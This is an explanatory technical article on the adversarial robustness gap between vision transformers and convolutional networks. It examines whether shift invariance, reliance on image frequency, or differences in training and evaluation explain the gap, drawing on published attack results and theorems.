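# Shift invariance and image frequency as explanations for the adversarial robustness gap between vision transformers and convolutional networks

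## The robustness gap and the terms needed to discuss it

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. For most of the 2010s, the most accurate classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across the picture. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and mixes information among all of them at once. An attacker with access to either kind of network can change the label it returns by altering the picture too slightly for people to see. In 2021 several groups reported that vision transformers are less vulnerable to such attacks. The robustness gap is the difference in accuracy between the two designs under the same attack, and there are three competing explanations for it. The first is that treating shifted copies of a picture alike makes convolutional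 networks easier to attack. The second is that convolutional networks depend on fine detail that is easily disrupted. The third is that most of the gap comes from differences in training and evaluation rather than architecture.

### Small perturbations and how attackers find them

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run labelled pictures through it and repeatedly adjust the weights to lower the loss, a penalty that is high when the correct label gets a low score. They choose the direction of each adjustment from the gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and changes the pixels to raise the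 loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the classic account of why tiny changes to an image are enough to change a classifier's output. A linear classifier's score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. Most of this literature uses ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard ImageNet input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives 150,528 pixel values. If ε is a thousandth of the full brightness range, the score can change by about 150 times the average size of a weight.

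Comparing the robustness of networks requires a limit on how much an attacker may change an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image x that the classifier labels correctly. Another valid image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives it a different label and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The difference between x and z is the adversarial perturbation.

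Distance here usually means one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 0.001 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.001 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.39. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm that changes only one value would change it by 39% of the brightness range, so limits on the two norms allow quite different perturbations.

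Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and an adversarial example exists within the budget only if the boundary passes within ε of the picture. The margin is the distance between two classes across the boundary, and half the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes x + ε·sign(∇L), where x is the image and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. This moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) note that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

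Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. After each step, the attacker clips the perturbation so that no value differs from the original by more than ε, then computes a new gradient at the resulting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. They also used the attack for a defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures. The first measurements of the robustness gap on ImageNet compared networks with standard training, which uses clean pictures.

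PGD can nevertheless overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual loss. When a network puts nearly all its confidence on the correct label, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples exist. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but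 two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of the models.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked pictures that end up with a wrong label. The two usually add up to 100%, but the attack success rate has a caveat that matters for the smallest budgets.

### What a shift does to each architecture

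A convolution uses a small grid of weights called a kernel, often 3 by 3. The network lays the kernel over one spot of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at the next spot with the same weights. The sums form a map of how strongly each spot matches the kernel's pattern. Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving a cat ten pixels to the right moves its response in the map by the same distance and changes nothing else.

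This property is shift equivariance. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes it as Shift(F(X)) = F(Shift(X)): shifting the picture X and then computing its features F gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. Shift invariance means F(X) = F(Shift(X)), so that the output does not change at all. Many convolutional networks get from equivariance to invariance by global average pooling. Near the end they replace each feature map with its average over all positions, and an average does not depend on where the large values sit. (Theory and some experiments use circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Nothing then leaves the picture, and the shift is the only change.)

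Real convolutional networks are not fully shift-invariant. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, remark that people long assumed they were, and name downsampling as a key reason the assumption fails. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second position to save computation. In an example from Zhang, keeping the larger value of each consecutive pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first result.

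After one layer of stride two, equivariance still holds for shifts by two pixels, and each further layer of stride two doubles that step. The VGG network that Zhang analyzed has five such layers, so equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. His test images were 32 pixels wide, so a circular shift by 32 pixels leaves them unchanged.

Zero padding breaks shift equivariance near the edges of an image. A kernel centred on a border pixel extends past the image, and designers usually fill the missing values with zeros. A pattern near the border therefore produces different outputs from the same pattern in the middle, and the network can learn to use this difference to infer position. Several older convolutional networks also end in fully connected layers, which are not shift-equivariant because each position has its own weight, so after a shift every value is multiplied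 by a different weight.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16, the "base" size with 16-pixel patches, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by the same table of weights to produce one vector per patch, called a token. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* that this first step is a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

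Self-attention then mixes the tokens. The network computes a query, key and value vector for each token. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key to measure how well they match, uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ)V. Nothing in it refers to position, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way without otherwise changing them. A circular shift by whole patches is one kind of shuffle, so self-attention on its own is shift equivariant.

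Attention without position information cannot distinguish a face from the same patches scrambled. Designers therefore add a position embedding to each token, a vector determined by the token's slot in the sequence regardless of the patch's content. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes the usual form, a learned matrix with one row per slot. With these embeddings, the same patch enters the attention step as a different vector in slot 5 than in slot 40. This removes the built-in equivariance even for shifts of exactly 16 pixels, which the patch step alone would have preserved.

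So neither architecture is fully shift equivariant, and they differ in degree. Ding and colleagues found that a transformer's global self-attention, normalisation and layers that process each token separately all preserve equivariance, while the patch step and the position embeddings break it. Training can also make up for much of what the design lacks. They measured shift consistency, the percentage of cases in which a model gives two shifted copies of a picture the same label, at 86.6% for a small vision transformer and 85.6% for a base one. With redesigned patch and position steps, both reached 100%. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) got the same result for four other transformer designs in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*. "Shift invariance" can therefore refer to a guarantee of the architecture or to the behaviour of a trained model, and an argument about one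 may not apply to the other.

### Frequency in pictures, perturbations and functions

The Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of light and dark across the whole frame. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (the number of stripes that fit into the picture), a magnitude (the strength of the contrast) and a phase (where the stripes fall). The inverse transform restores the picture exactly. Low frequencies carry broad areas, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high frequencies carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise. The zero-frequency part, called the DC component, is proportional to average brightness. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the first explanation of the gap, defines the DC component of a signal of d values as their sum divided by √d.

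A circular shift by s places multiplies the wave of frequency k by e^(2πiks/d), a complex number of magnitude one, so it changes the wave's phase but not its magnitude. The DC component, where k = 0, does not change.

The discrete cosine transform is closely related to the Fourier transform, but it uses only cosine waves and stores one real number for each instead of a magnitude and a phase. Filtering an image with either transform means applying the transform, setting the unwanted coefficients to zero, and applying the inverse transform. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones.

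Filtering experiments measure different properties depending on whether they filter the image or the perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) measured frequency reliance, the bands of an image that a model needs, by filtering images and checking how many the networks could still classify. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) measured frequency sensitivity, the bands of a perturbation that change the predicted label most, by filtering the perturbation and adding what remained to an intact image.

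A classifier's sensitivity to losing a frequency band can differ from its sensitivity to noise in that band, as a linear classifier shows. With a suitably scaled cosine transform, its score is a sum of terms WₖXₖ, one per wave, where Wₖ is the classifier's weight on that wave and Xₖ is the amount of it in the picture. Filtering out a band deletes its terms WₖXₖ, so the effect depends on both the weights and how much of each wave the picture contained. Adding a perturbation of size δ to a wave changes the score by Wₖδ, regardless of Xₖ. Photographs contain little energy at high frequencies, so a classifier can have large high-frequency weights and lose almost no accuracy on blurred pictures, yet still change its label under faint high-frequency noise.

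Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions first. Singla and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 that studies it. Frequency here refers to how fast the network's score changes as one picture gradually turns into another, not to stripes within a picture. For example, a score that measures the strength of the finest possible checkerboard pattern in an image depends entirely on the highest image frequency. But the score is a linear function of the image, so it varies as slowly as a non-constant function can.

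Papers on the robustness gap often use evidence about one of these notions to draw conclusions about another. Benz and colleagues infer robustness from experiments with filtered images, reasoning that fragile features tend to be high-frequency. Shao and colleagues reason in the other direction, from experiments with filtered perturbations to the claim that transformers learn fewer high-frequency features. Either inference could be correct, but neither experiment establishes the conclusion drawn from it.

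### The gap as first measured

Benz and colleagues attacked publicly available models with 20 steps of PGD at five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.1/255 to 3/255, on ImageNet-style pictures from a 2017 competition. At 0.3/255, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of pictures for ViT-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. This ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the ordinary ImageNet. For a version trained only on the ordinary ImageNet, the success rate was 68.3%, still clearly lower than for ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 was also more robust under the ℓ2 norm. An attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change sufficient to fool a model needed an average perturbation of 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues wrote that, with public models, it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture.

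Shao and colleagues used both PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, robust accuracy was 39.8% for ViT-B/16, 48.1% for the smaller ViT-S/16 and 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of the 50-layer network. Accuracy on clean images was similar (75.7% for ViT-B/16 and 77.6% for the ResNet). Under 40 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 48.9%, 55.4% and 28.2%, respectively. The stronger attack lowered the ResNet's accuracy more than the transformers', widening the gap between ViT-B/16 and the ResNet from about 21 points to about 27. One would expect AutoAttack to shrink the transformers' lead if that lead came from gradients that PGD cannot use.

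The budgets are very small, however. An ordinary digital picture stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, so its smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of that step, and a budget of 0.3/255 is three tenths of it. If the pixel values start on the 256-level grid, saving the attacked picture as a normal image file would round the perturbation away.

Little of the gap remains once the attacker can change each pixel value by one full step, or 1/255. At that size, Benz and colleagues found attack success rates of 97.5% for ViT-B/16 and 99.5% for ResNet-50. At 3/255, PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time against every model they tested. When Shao and colleagues used AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 5.4% for ViT-B/16 and 0.2% for the ResNet at ε = 0.003, and to about zero for nearly every model at 0.01. None of these networks is secure. The gap means that a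 transformer's decision boundary tends to lie somewhat farther from the images than a convolutional network's, though all these distances are tiny.

The choice of attack can distort the comparison at the larger budgets. At 3/255, single-step FGSM succeeded on only 67.3% of images against the ViT-L/16 with extra training data, so about a third of them looked safe. PGD succeeded on 100% at the same budget.

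Attack success rates at the smallest perturbation budget can mislead because Benz and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even if the model misclassified the image before the attack. ViT-L/16 (ImageNet-1K), the large transformer trained only on ImageNet, misclassified 20.8% of the clean images, while ResNet-50 misclassified only 7.0%. The competition images exaggerate this difference in accuracy, which is 13.8 points on this set but 3.3 points on ImageNet itself. The clean errors count toward the success rates at 0.1/255, which are 44.9% for the transformer and 35.8% for ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues interpret results of this kind as a reversal, with transformers less robust than convolutional networks to very small perturbations.

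The corrected attack success rate is the raw rate minus the model's initial error rate, divided by the share of pictures it first classified correctly. This gives (44.9 − 20.8) / 79.2, or about 30%, for the transformer and (35.8 − 7.0) / 93.0, or about 31%, for the ResNet. The calculation assumes that pictures misclassified before the attack stay misclassified under it, which is a safe assumption when the attack pushes the model away from the correct label. The table applies the correction to four of the models at two budgets, using the raw percentages from Benz and colleagues.

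| Model | Wrong before attack | 0.1/255, all pictures | 0.1/255, first correct | 0.3/255, all pictures | 0.3/255, first correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3 | 22.6 | 15 | 63.6 | 60 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-1K) | 14.4 | 29.2 | 17 | 68.3 | 63 |
| ViT-L/16 (ImageNet-1K) | 20.8 | 44.9 | 30 | 77.0 | 71 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 31 | 86.3 | 85 |

With the correction, the apparent reversal disappears, and ViT-L/16 (ImageNet-1K) is level with ResNet-50 at 0.1/255. At 0.3/255, the correction widens ViT-L/16's lead from 9 points to 14, but ViT-B/16's lead only from 23 to 25.

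## The case that shift invariance reduces robustness

The measurements on ImageNet suggest that a convolutional network's decision boundary passes closer to its images than a transformer's does. Singla and colleagues offer a possible geometric explanation. A classifier that gives every shifted copy of an image the same label must keep all of those copies on one side of its boundary. This rules out most possible boundaries, and those that remain can lie much closer to the original image. They prove this for circular shifts, in linear classifiers and one simple kind of neural network, then look for the same effect in trained networks.

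### A linear classifier that must ignore shifts

A linear classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of the pixel values in an image x weighted by w, and compares it with a threshold T. Normally w can be any pattern, so the classifier can detect a bright spot in the top left corner and ignore everything else. Suppose the image has d pixels, and the scores of all d of its circular shifts must fall on the same side of T as the original's. A detector for the top left corner no longer works, because most of the shifts move the bright spot somewhere else.

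Theorem 1 of Singla and colleagues shows that such a classifier can separate two classes only if their DC components do not overlap, meaning that every image in one class has a lower average brightness than every image in the other. The best boundary then gives every pixel the same weight. The margin is the lowest DC component in the brighter class minus the highest in the darker class, so edges, textures and shapes do not contribute to it.

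The proof rests on an average. Take an image x from the class that scores below T. All d of its shifts score below T, so the average of their scores is below T too. Because the score is linear, the average of the scores equals the score of the average image. In the average of all d shifts, each pixel value of x has visited each position exactly once, so the result is a flat grey image. Writing xˢ for the image shifted by s places and f_dc for the DC component, this gives

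(1/d) Σₛ w·xˢ = f_dc(w) f_dc(x).

The product f_dc(w) f_dc(x) is therefore less than T for every image in the lower class and greater than T for every image in the upper class. Since f_dc(w) is the same for all images, only f_dc(x) can separate the classes.

Two four-pixel signals show how restrictive this is. The shifts of 1, 1, 0, 0 average to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and so do the shifts of 1, 0, 1, 0. If a linear classifier put every shift of the first signal below T and every shift of the second above T, it would have to put this flat grey average both below and above T. So no linear classifier can separate the two sets of shifts this way, even though the patterns look different.

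The same average also limits the margin. If w has length one, differences in score are distances. The lowest-scoring shift of an upper-class image cannot score above that image's average, and the highest-scoring shift of a lower-class image cannot score below its average. The gap between them is therefore at most f_dc(w) times the difference between the two DC components. Since f_dc(w) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the weights are equal, any variation among the weights makes the margin smaller.

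Theorem 1 does not depend on convolution. It applies to any linear classifier that has to label all the shifts correctly, whether the requirement comes from the architecture or from the training data. Singla and colleagues note that training a shift-invariant network resembles training a fully connected network on every shifted version of the training set. This complicates applying the argument to transformers, which also have to learn to ignore many shifts because photographs show objects in many positions and engineers commonly crop training images at random. Shift invariance can explain the robustness gap only if transformers are still less shift-invariant than convolutional networks after training.

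### A white dot and a black dot

The smallest example has two classes with one image each. Both images are grey (pixel value 0) except for a single dot in the same place, which is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. The two images are therefore a distance of 2 apart. A linear classifier that doesn't have to be shift invariant can put its boundary halfway between them, so the margin is 2 and each image is a distance of 1 from the boundary. An attacker has to turn the dot grey to reach the boundary.

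If the classifier must also label all shifts of each image correctly, Theorem 1 applies. The DC components are 1/√d and −1/√d, so the margin falls to 2/√d and the distance to the boundary to 1/√d. This distance is about 0.036 for a 28 by 28 pixel image and 0.0045 for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

The attack that achieves this distance darkens every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/d. The sum of the pixel values drops from 1 to 0, which puts the image exactly on the boundary, and any further darkening changes the label. The d changes of size 1/d have an ℓ2 norm of √(d × 1/d²), or 1/√d. At 224 by 224 pixels, each value moves by only 0.00002, and the white dot remains as visible as before. The contrast is even greater in the ℓ∞ norm, where the attacker needs a change of 1 against the unconstrained classifier and 1/d against the constrained one.

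The unconstrained classifier reads the dot in one place, so only changes in that place matter. The shift-invariant classifier adds up evidence from all d places, and an attacker can cancel one strong piece of evidence with d very weak ones. Spreading a change this way is cheap in the ℓ2 norm, which squares each change before adding. (The resulting perturbation is a uniform change in brightness, the opposite of the fine detail in the frequency explanation.)

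Singla and colleagues also trained real networks on the two dot images. They measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example with DDN, an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. The perturbation had a norm close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the shift-invariant convolutional network, so the convolutional network became easier to attack as the images grew. An earlier workshop version of the paper shows the attacked images at d = 225, where the change for the convolutional network is already imperceptible.

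### Carrying the result over to neural networks

Neural networks are not linear, so Theorem 1 does not cover the networks trained on the dots. A shift-invariant network can in principle use much more than average brightness. For example, it could separate 1, 1, 0, 0 from 1, 0, 1, 0 by checking whether two neighbouring pixels are both bright, which is true of every circular shift of the first signal and of none of the second. Theorem 2 explains the trained networks' behaviour using infinitely wide networks, for which the outcome of training has an exact formula.

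The formula uses the neural tangent kernel. Suppose that a network with weights θ gives the output f(x) for image x, and take one small training step on x. The step moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x), taken with respect to the weights. The output for some other image z then changes in proportion to

k(z, x) = ∇f(z)·∇f(x).

This number, the kernel, measures how strongly training on x moves the output for z. In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change, but in a network with infinitely many hidden units, or channels if it is convolutional, the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the kernel remains constant. It then depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights.

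Training such a network with a squared loss gives the same result as kernel regression. The prediction for a new image z is a weighted sum of k(z, xᵢ) over the training images xᵢ, with weights chosen so that the predictions match the training labels. When the two training images are x, with label 1, and −x, with label −1, z gets the label 1 if k(z, x) is larger than k(z, −x).

Singla and colleagues apply this rule to a fully connected network with two layers and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums). Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The kernel is

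k(z, x) = (1/π)(2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ),

where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x by −x turns φ into π − φ and reverses the sign of z·x, which gives

k(z, −x) = (1/π)(−2 z·x φ + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ).

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the sine terms and leaves 2 z·x. The boundary is therefore the set of images z with z·x = 0, a flat surface perpendicular to x. The distance from x to this surface is the length of x, which is 1 for the dot image regardless of the number of pixels.

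The convolutional network in the theorem also has two layers and no biases. It uses circular padding and ends in global average pooling. Its kernel K(z, x) is the average of the fully connected kernel k over all pairs of one patch from z and one from x. The same cancellation happens in every pair, so K(z, x) − K(z, −x) is proportional to the sum of the pairs' dot products. That sum equals the dot product of the sum of all patches of z and the sum of all patches of x.

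Each pixel appears once in every position of a patch as the filter slides around, so every entry in the sum of all patches of z equals the sum of z's pixels. The difference between the kernels is therefore proportional to (Σzᵢ)(Σxᵢ). The boundary is the set of images whose pixels sum to zero, and its normal is 1_d, the vector of d ones. The distance from x to this boundary is the size of x's DC component, which is 1/√d for the dot.

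The theorem assumes that the matrix of kernel values between the training images is invertible, which excludes pairs of images that the network cannot be trained to separate. ReLU satisfies σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, so for a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x at any width. In the convolutional version with global average pooling, this difference is a constant times the sum of x's pixels. If the pixels sum to zero, the network gives x and −x the same output whatever its weights are.

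None of these simplifications applies to two ordinary photographs, which are not negatives of each other, or to a network with dozens of layers and bias terms. A network that classifies ImageNet pictures correctly also cannot rely only on average brightness, since many classes share the same range of brightness. The trained networks in the dot experiment follow the predicted curve even though they are not infinitely wide, so the result extends somewhat beyond the theorem, but how far has to be determined by experiment.

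### Fully connected against shift-invariant networks

Singla and colleagues began with MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains items of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Fully connected networks classify such simple images reasonably well, so the comparison is not between a good classifier and a poor one.

The convolutional networks had a single convolutional layer with stride one and circular padding, followed by global average pooling, which made them fully shift-invariant. The attack was 10-step PGD in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The two designs had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected networks lost less accuracy under attack, especially at large budgets. However, the designs differ in more than shift invariance. A convolutional filter smaller than the image takes input from only a small region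 at a time, while every hidden unit of a fully connected network takes input from the whole image.

A further experiment removes most of that difference by changing only the padding. Each network has 1,000 filters of size 28, as wide as the images. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected, with 1,000 hidden units. Padding the image gives each filter more positions, and pooling averages over them. As the padding grew from 0 to 28, shift consistency rose from 18.06% to 97.80% and robustness fell. The starting consistency is not far above the 10% agreement that random labels would produce with ten equally common classes.

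This is the cleanest evidence in the paper. Extra padding doesn't change the size of the filters, or the number of weights, because pooling reduces each filter's map to one number regardless of the padding. It does reduce each position's contribution to the pooled average, but this dilution is also how the dot example makes a network vulnerable, so it is hard to call it a separate cause here. The main limitation is that the networks have only one hidden layer and the images are small and simple.

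Singla and colleagues then turned to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, which are harder for shallow networks to classify. They trained several ResNets, which are only approximately shift-invariant, and compared them with the fully connected networks. The ResNets were much more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack, especially at large budgets. Clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the ResNets' lower robustness, but differences in depth or normalization layers could.

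### AlexNet and the larger datasets

Fully connected networks are too inaccurate on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so Singla and colleagues looked for networks that happen to be less shift-invariant than others. Their main candidate was AlexNet, an early convolutional network with fully connected layers in place of global average pooling.

One CIFAR-10 experiment compared AlexNet, five ResNets and Sparse-MLP, a fully connected network in which training removes most of the connections. AlexNet and the ResNets trained for 200 epochs (complete passes through the training images) with the same optimizer. Shift consistency was 34.79% for AlexNet, 29.18% for Sparse-MLP and above 75% for every ResNet. The less consistent networks were less accurate on clean images but more robust. AlexNet's accuracy fell much more slowly than the ResNets' accuracy as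 the attack grew stronger.

On ImageNet, the team attacked pretrained networks from a public library. They took the shift consistencies from Zhang, who had measured 78.11% for AlexNet and more than 85% for all the other convolutional networks. AlexNet was again the outlier, less consistent and more robust than the others. Another paper had attributed adversarial vulnerability to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training. AlexNet doesn't use batch normalization, which could have explained its robustness. But versions of VGG without batch normalization were also much less robust than AlexNet, and they were more consistent under shifts.

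However, AlexNet is weak evidence for a causal claim. It is older, shallower and less accurate than the networks it was compared with, and any of these properties could explain its robustness. One outlier also cannot establish a trend among the other networks. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical basis for ranking realistic networks by shift invariance, and that shift consistency may not fully capture the property in their theorem. Two networks can have the same consistency even if one changes its label after a tiny shift and the other only after a large one.

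### Dimension or margin

Shift invariance can reduce the margin, as the theorems describe, but it can also increase the dimension of the data, because the shifts of a few images can span many more dimensions than the images themselves. Earlier work had linked high-dimensional data to adversarial vulnerability. Singla and colleagues used synthetic signals of 2,000 values to separate the two effects.

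In one dataset, each class contained n random vectors at right angles to one another. The vectors of a class span only n dimensions, but their shifts span all 2,000 dimensions. With n = 50, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. With n = 200, the distances were 0.060 and 0.024. But the shift-invariant network was more robust on signals made of pure waves, whose shifts add no dimensions.

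They then gave every vector in a class a shared component of size p, which guarantees a margin of at least √2·p however many vectors there are. They tested only the fully connected network on these signals, because the shared component does not control the margin between shifted copies. Without the shared component (p = 0), raising n from 50 to 200 reduced the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, the same increase reduced it only from 0.181 to 0.170, so adding dimensions did little harm once the margin had a guaranteed minimum. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by shrinking the margin, and that the number of dimensions matters mainly when it also shrinks the margin.

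### From convolutional networks to transformers

The evidence so far does not involve transformers, and extending the explanation to them rests on another comparison of shift consistency. Singla and colleagues report 83.51% for ViT-B/16 and 78.06% for ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Two ResNets from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, designed for pretraining on large image collections, reached 87.23% and 88.31%. The transformers are less consistent and, in the published comparisons, more robust. This fits the explanation, but Singla and colleagues present the link as a conjecture.

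That caution is appropriate, partly because ViT-B/16 trails the two BiT networks in consistency by only 4 to 5 percentage points. By comparison, consistency rose by almost 80 points in the padding experiment, and AlexNet trailed the ResNets on CIFAR-10 by more than 40. Even if the padding result holds on photographs, such a small difference in consistency would not necessarily produce the 27-point gap that Shao and colleagues measured under AutoAttack. The base-sized transformer that Ding and colleagues tested was about as consistent as the less consistent convolutional networks on ImageNet. Which design is more consistent may therefore depend on which trained models one compares and how far one shifts the images.

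If low shift invariance makes transformers robust, ViT-B/32 should also be clearly more robust than ViT-B/16 when both have the same training. ViT-B/32 is more than 5 points less consistent than ViT-B/16, a larger difference than the one between ViT-B/16 and the BiT networks.

### Two striped images

Benz and colleagues included a transformer in an experiment much like the one with the dots. They used two images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a black stripe through the centre of a grey background, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer of nearly equal size to tell the two images apart. Then they measured the ℓ2 norm of the perturbations produced by DDN and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack.

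| Network | Weights (millions) | C&W norm | DDN norm | Visible pattern in the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 | 12.55 | 17.36 | Stripes repeated across the image |
| Fully connected | 4.82 | 25.06 | 25.39 | One stripe in the centre |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 | 27.82 | 59.99 | Square patches |

The C&W attack fooled the convolutional network with a perturbation about half as large as it needed for either the transformer or the fully connected network. The fully connected network is a useful control because it has no attention and no patches, yet its result is close to the transformer's. Neither of these two networks is built to treat all positions alike.

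The shape of the perturbations also supports this explanation. Each attack adds faint stripes in the direction of the opposite class. The fully connected network responds to a stripe only in the centre, where the training images had one, so the attack adds a single stripe there. The convolutional network responds to a stripe anywhere, so the attack fills the image with them. As in the dot example, many weak changes together outweigh one strong feature. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern when they used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 40, which was large enough to fool the networks on both images.

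However, the stripe experiment does not test Theorem 1. If the two stripes are equally long, wide and dark, both images have the same average brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier cannot separate them. The convolutional network must then have used a nonlinear feature, such as the direction of an edge. The experiment therefore suggests that pooling over positions can make attacks easier even when the DC component carries no information. That would make the explanation more relevant to photographs, but no theorem covers this case.

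The two attacks also give different results for the transformer. Both search for the smallest perturbation, so DDN's result of 59.99 only means that it failed to find the perturbation of 27.82 that C&W found. A smaller one may exist. The result for the fully connected network is more reliable, since the two attacks differ by only about 1%.

Two training images can show that an effect is possible and how it works, but not how large it is on natural images, where a network must fit thousands of examples at once and its decision boundary has much less freedom. On photographs, the C&W attack needed a perturbation only about 1.3 times as large for ViT-B/16 as for ResNet-50, while on the stripes the ratio between the transformer and the convolutional network was 2.2. Two images also cannot show how a network classifies images it has never seen. A success rate computed from them can only be 0%,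 50% or 100%, which Benz and colleagues say limits its value. They also call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability "vague".

### Attacks that shift the image

Shift invariance does protect against an attacker who can only shift the image. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a transformer designed to give consistent labels even when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel. Its test counts an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly at every circular shift on a grid of 169 positions. The smallest version of the redesigned transformer lost 2% of its accuracy and a larger one lost less than 1%, while ordinary versions lost 25% and 14%.

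This protection may not extend far beyond circular shifts. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares variants of a similar transformer, some of them exactly invariant to circular shifts. The invariant ones resisted circular shifts much better than a variant that kept its position embeddings, but the differences shrank under realistic shifts, where the attacker cropped or interpolated the image.

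Robustness to shifts and robustness to small pixel changes can work against each other. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) found that training networks against progressively larger pixel perturbations made them progressively less robust to spatial changes such as translations and rotations. An earlier paper from the same group, which Singla and colleagues cite as especially relevant, found that making networks more invariant to rotation made them less robust to pixel perturbations. The two results suggest that other kinds of invariance, not only shift invariance, can reduce robustness to pixel perturbations.

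*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) suggests instead that building the symmetries of natural images into a convolutional network might make it more robust, even without adversarial training, because adversarial perturbations often violate those symmetries. But the paper proposes equivariance, while Theorem 1 concerns invariance. An equivariant layer still records where each feature is. The constraint in Theorem 1 arises only when the classifier must give all shifted copies of an image the same label, as it must after global average pooling.

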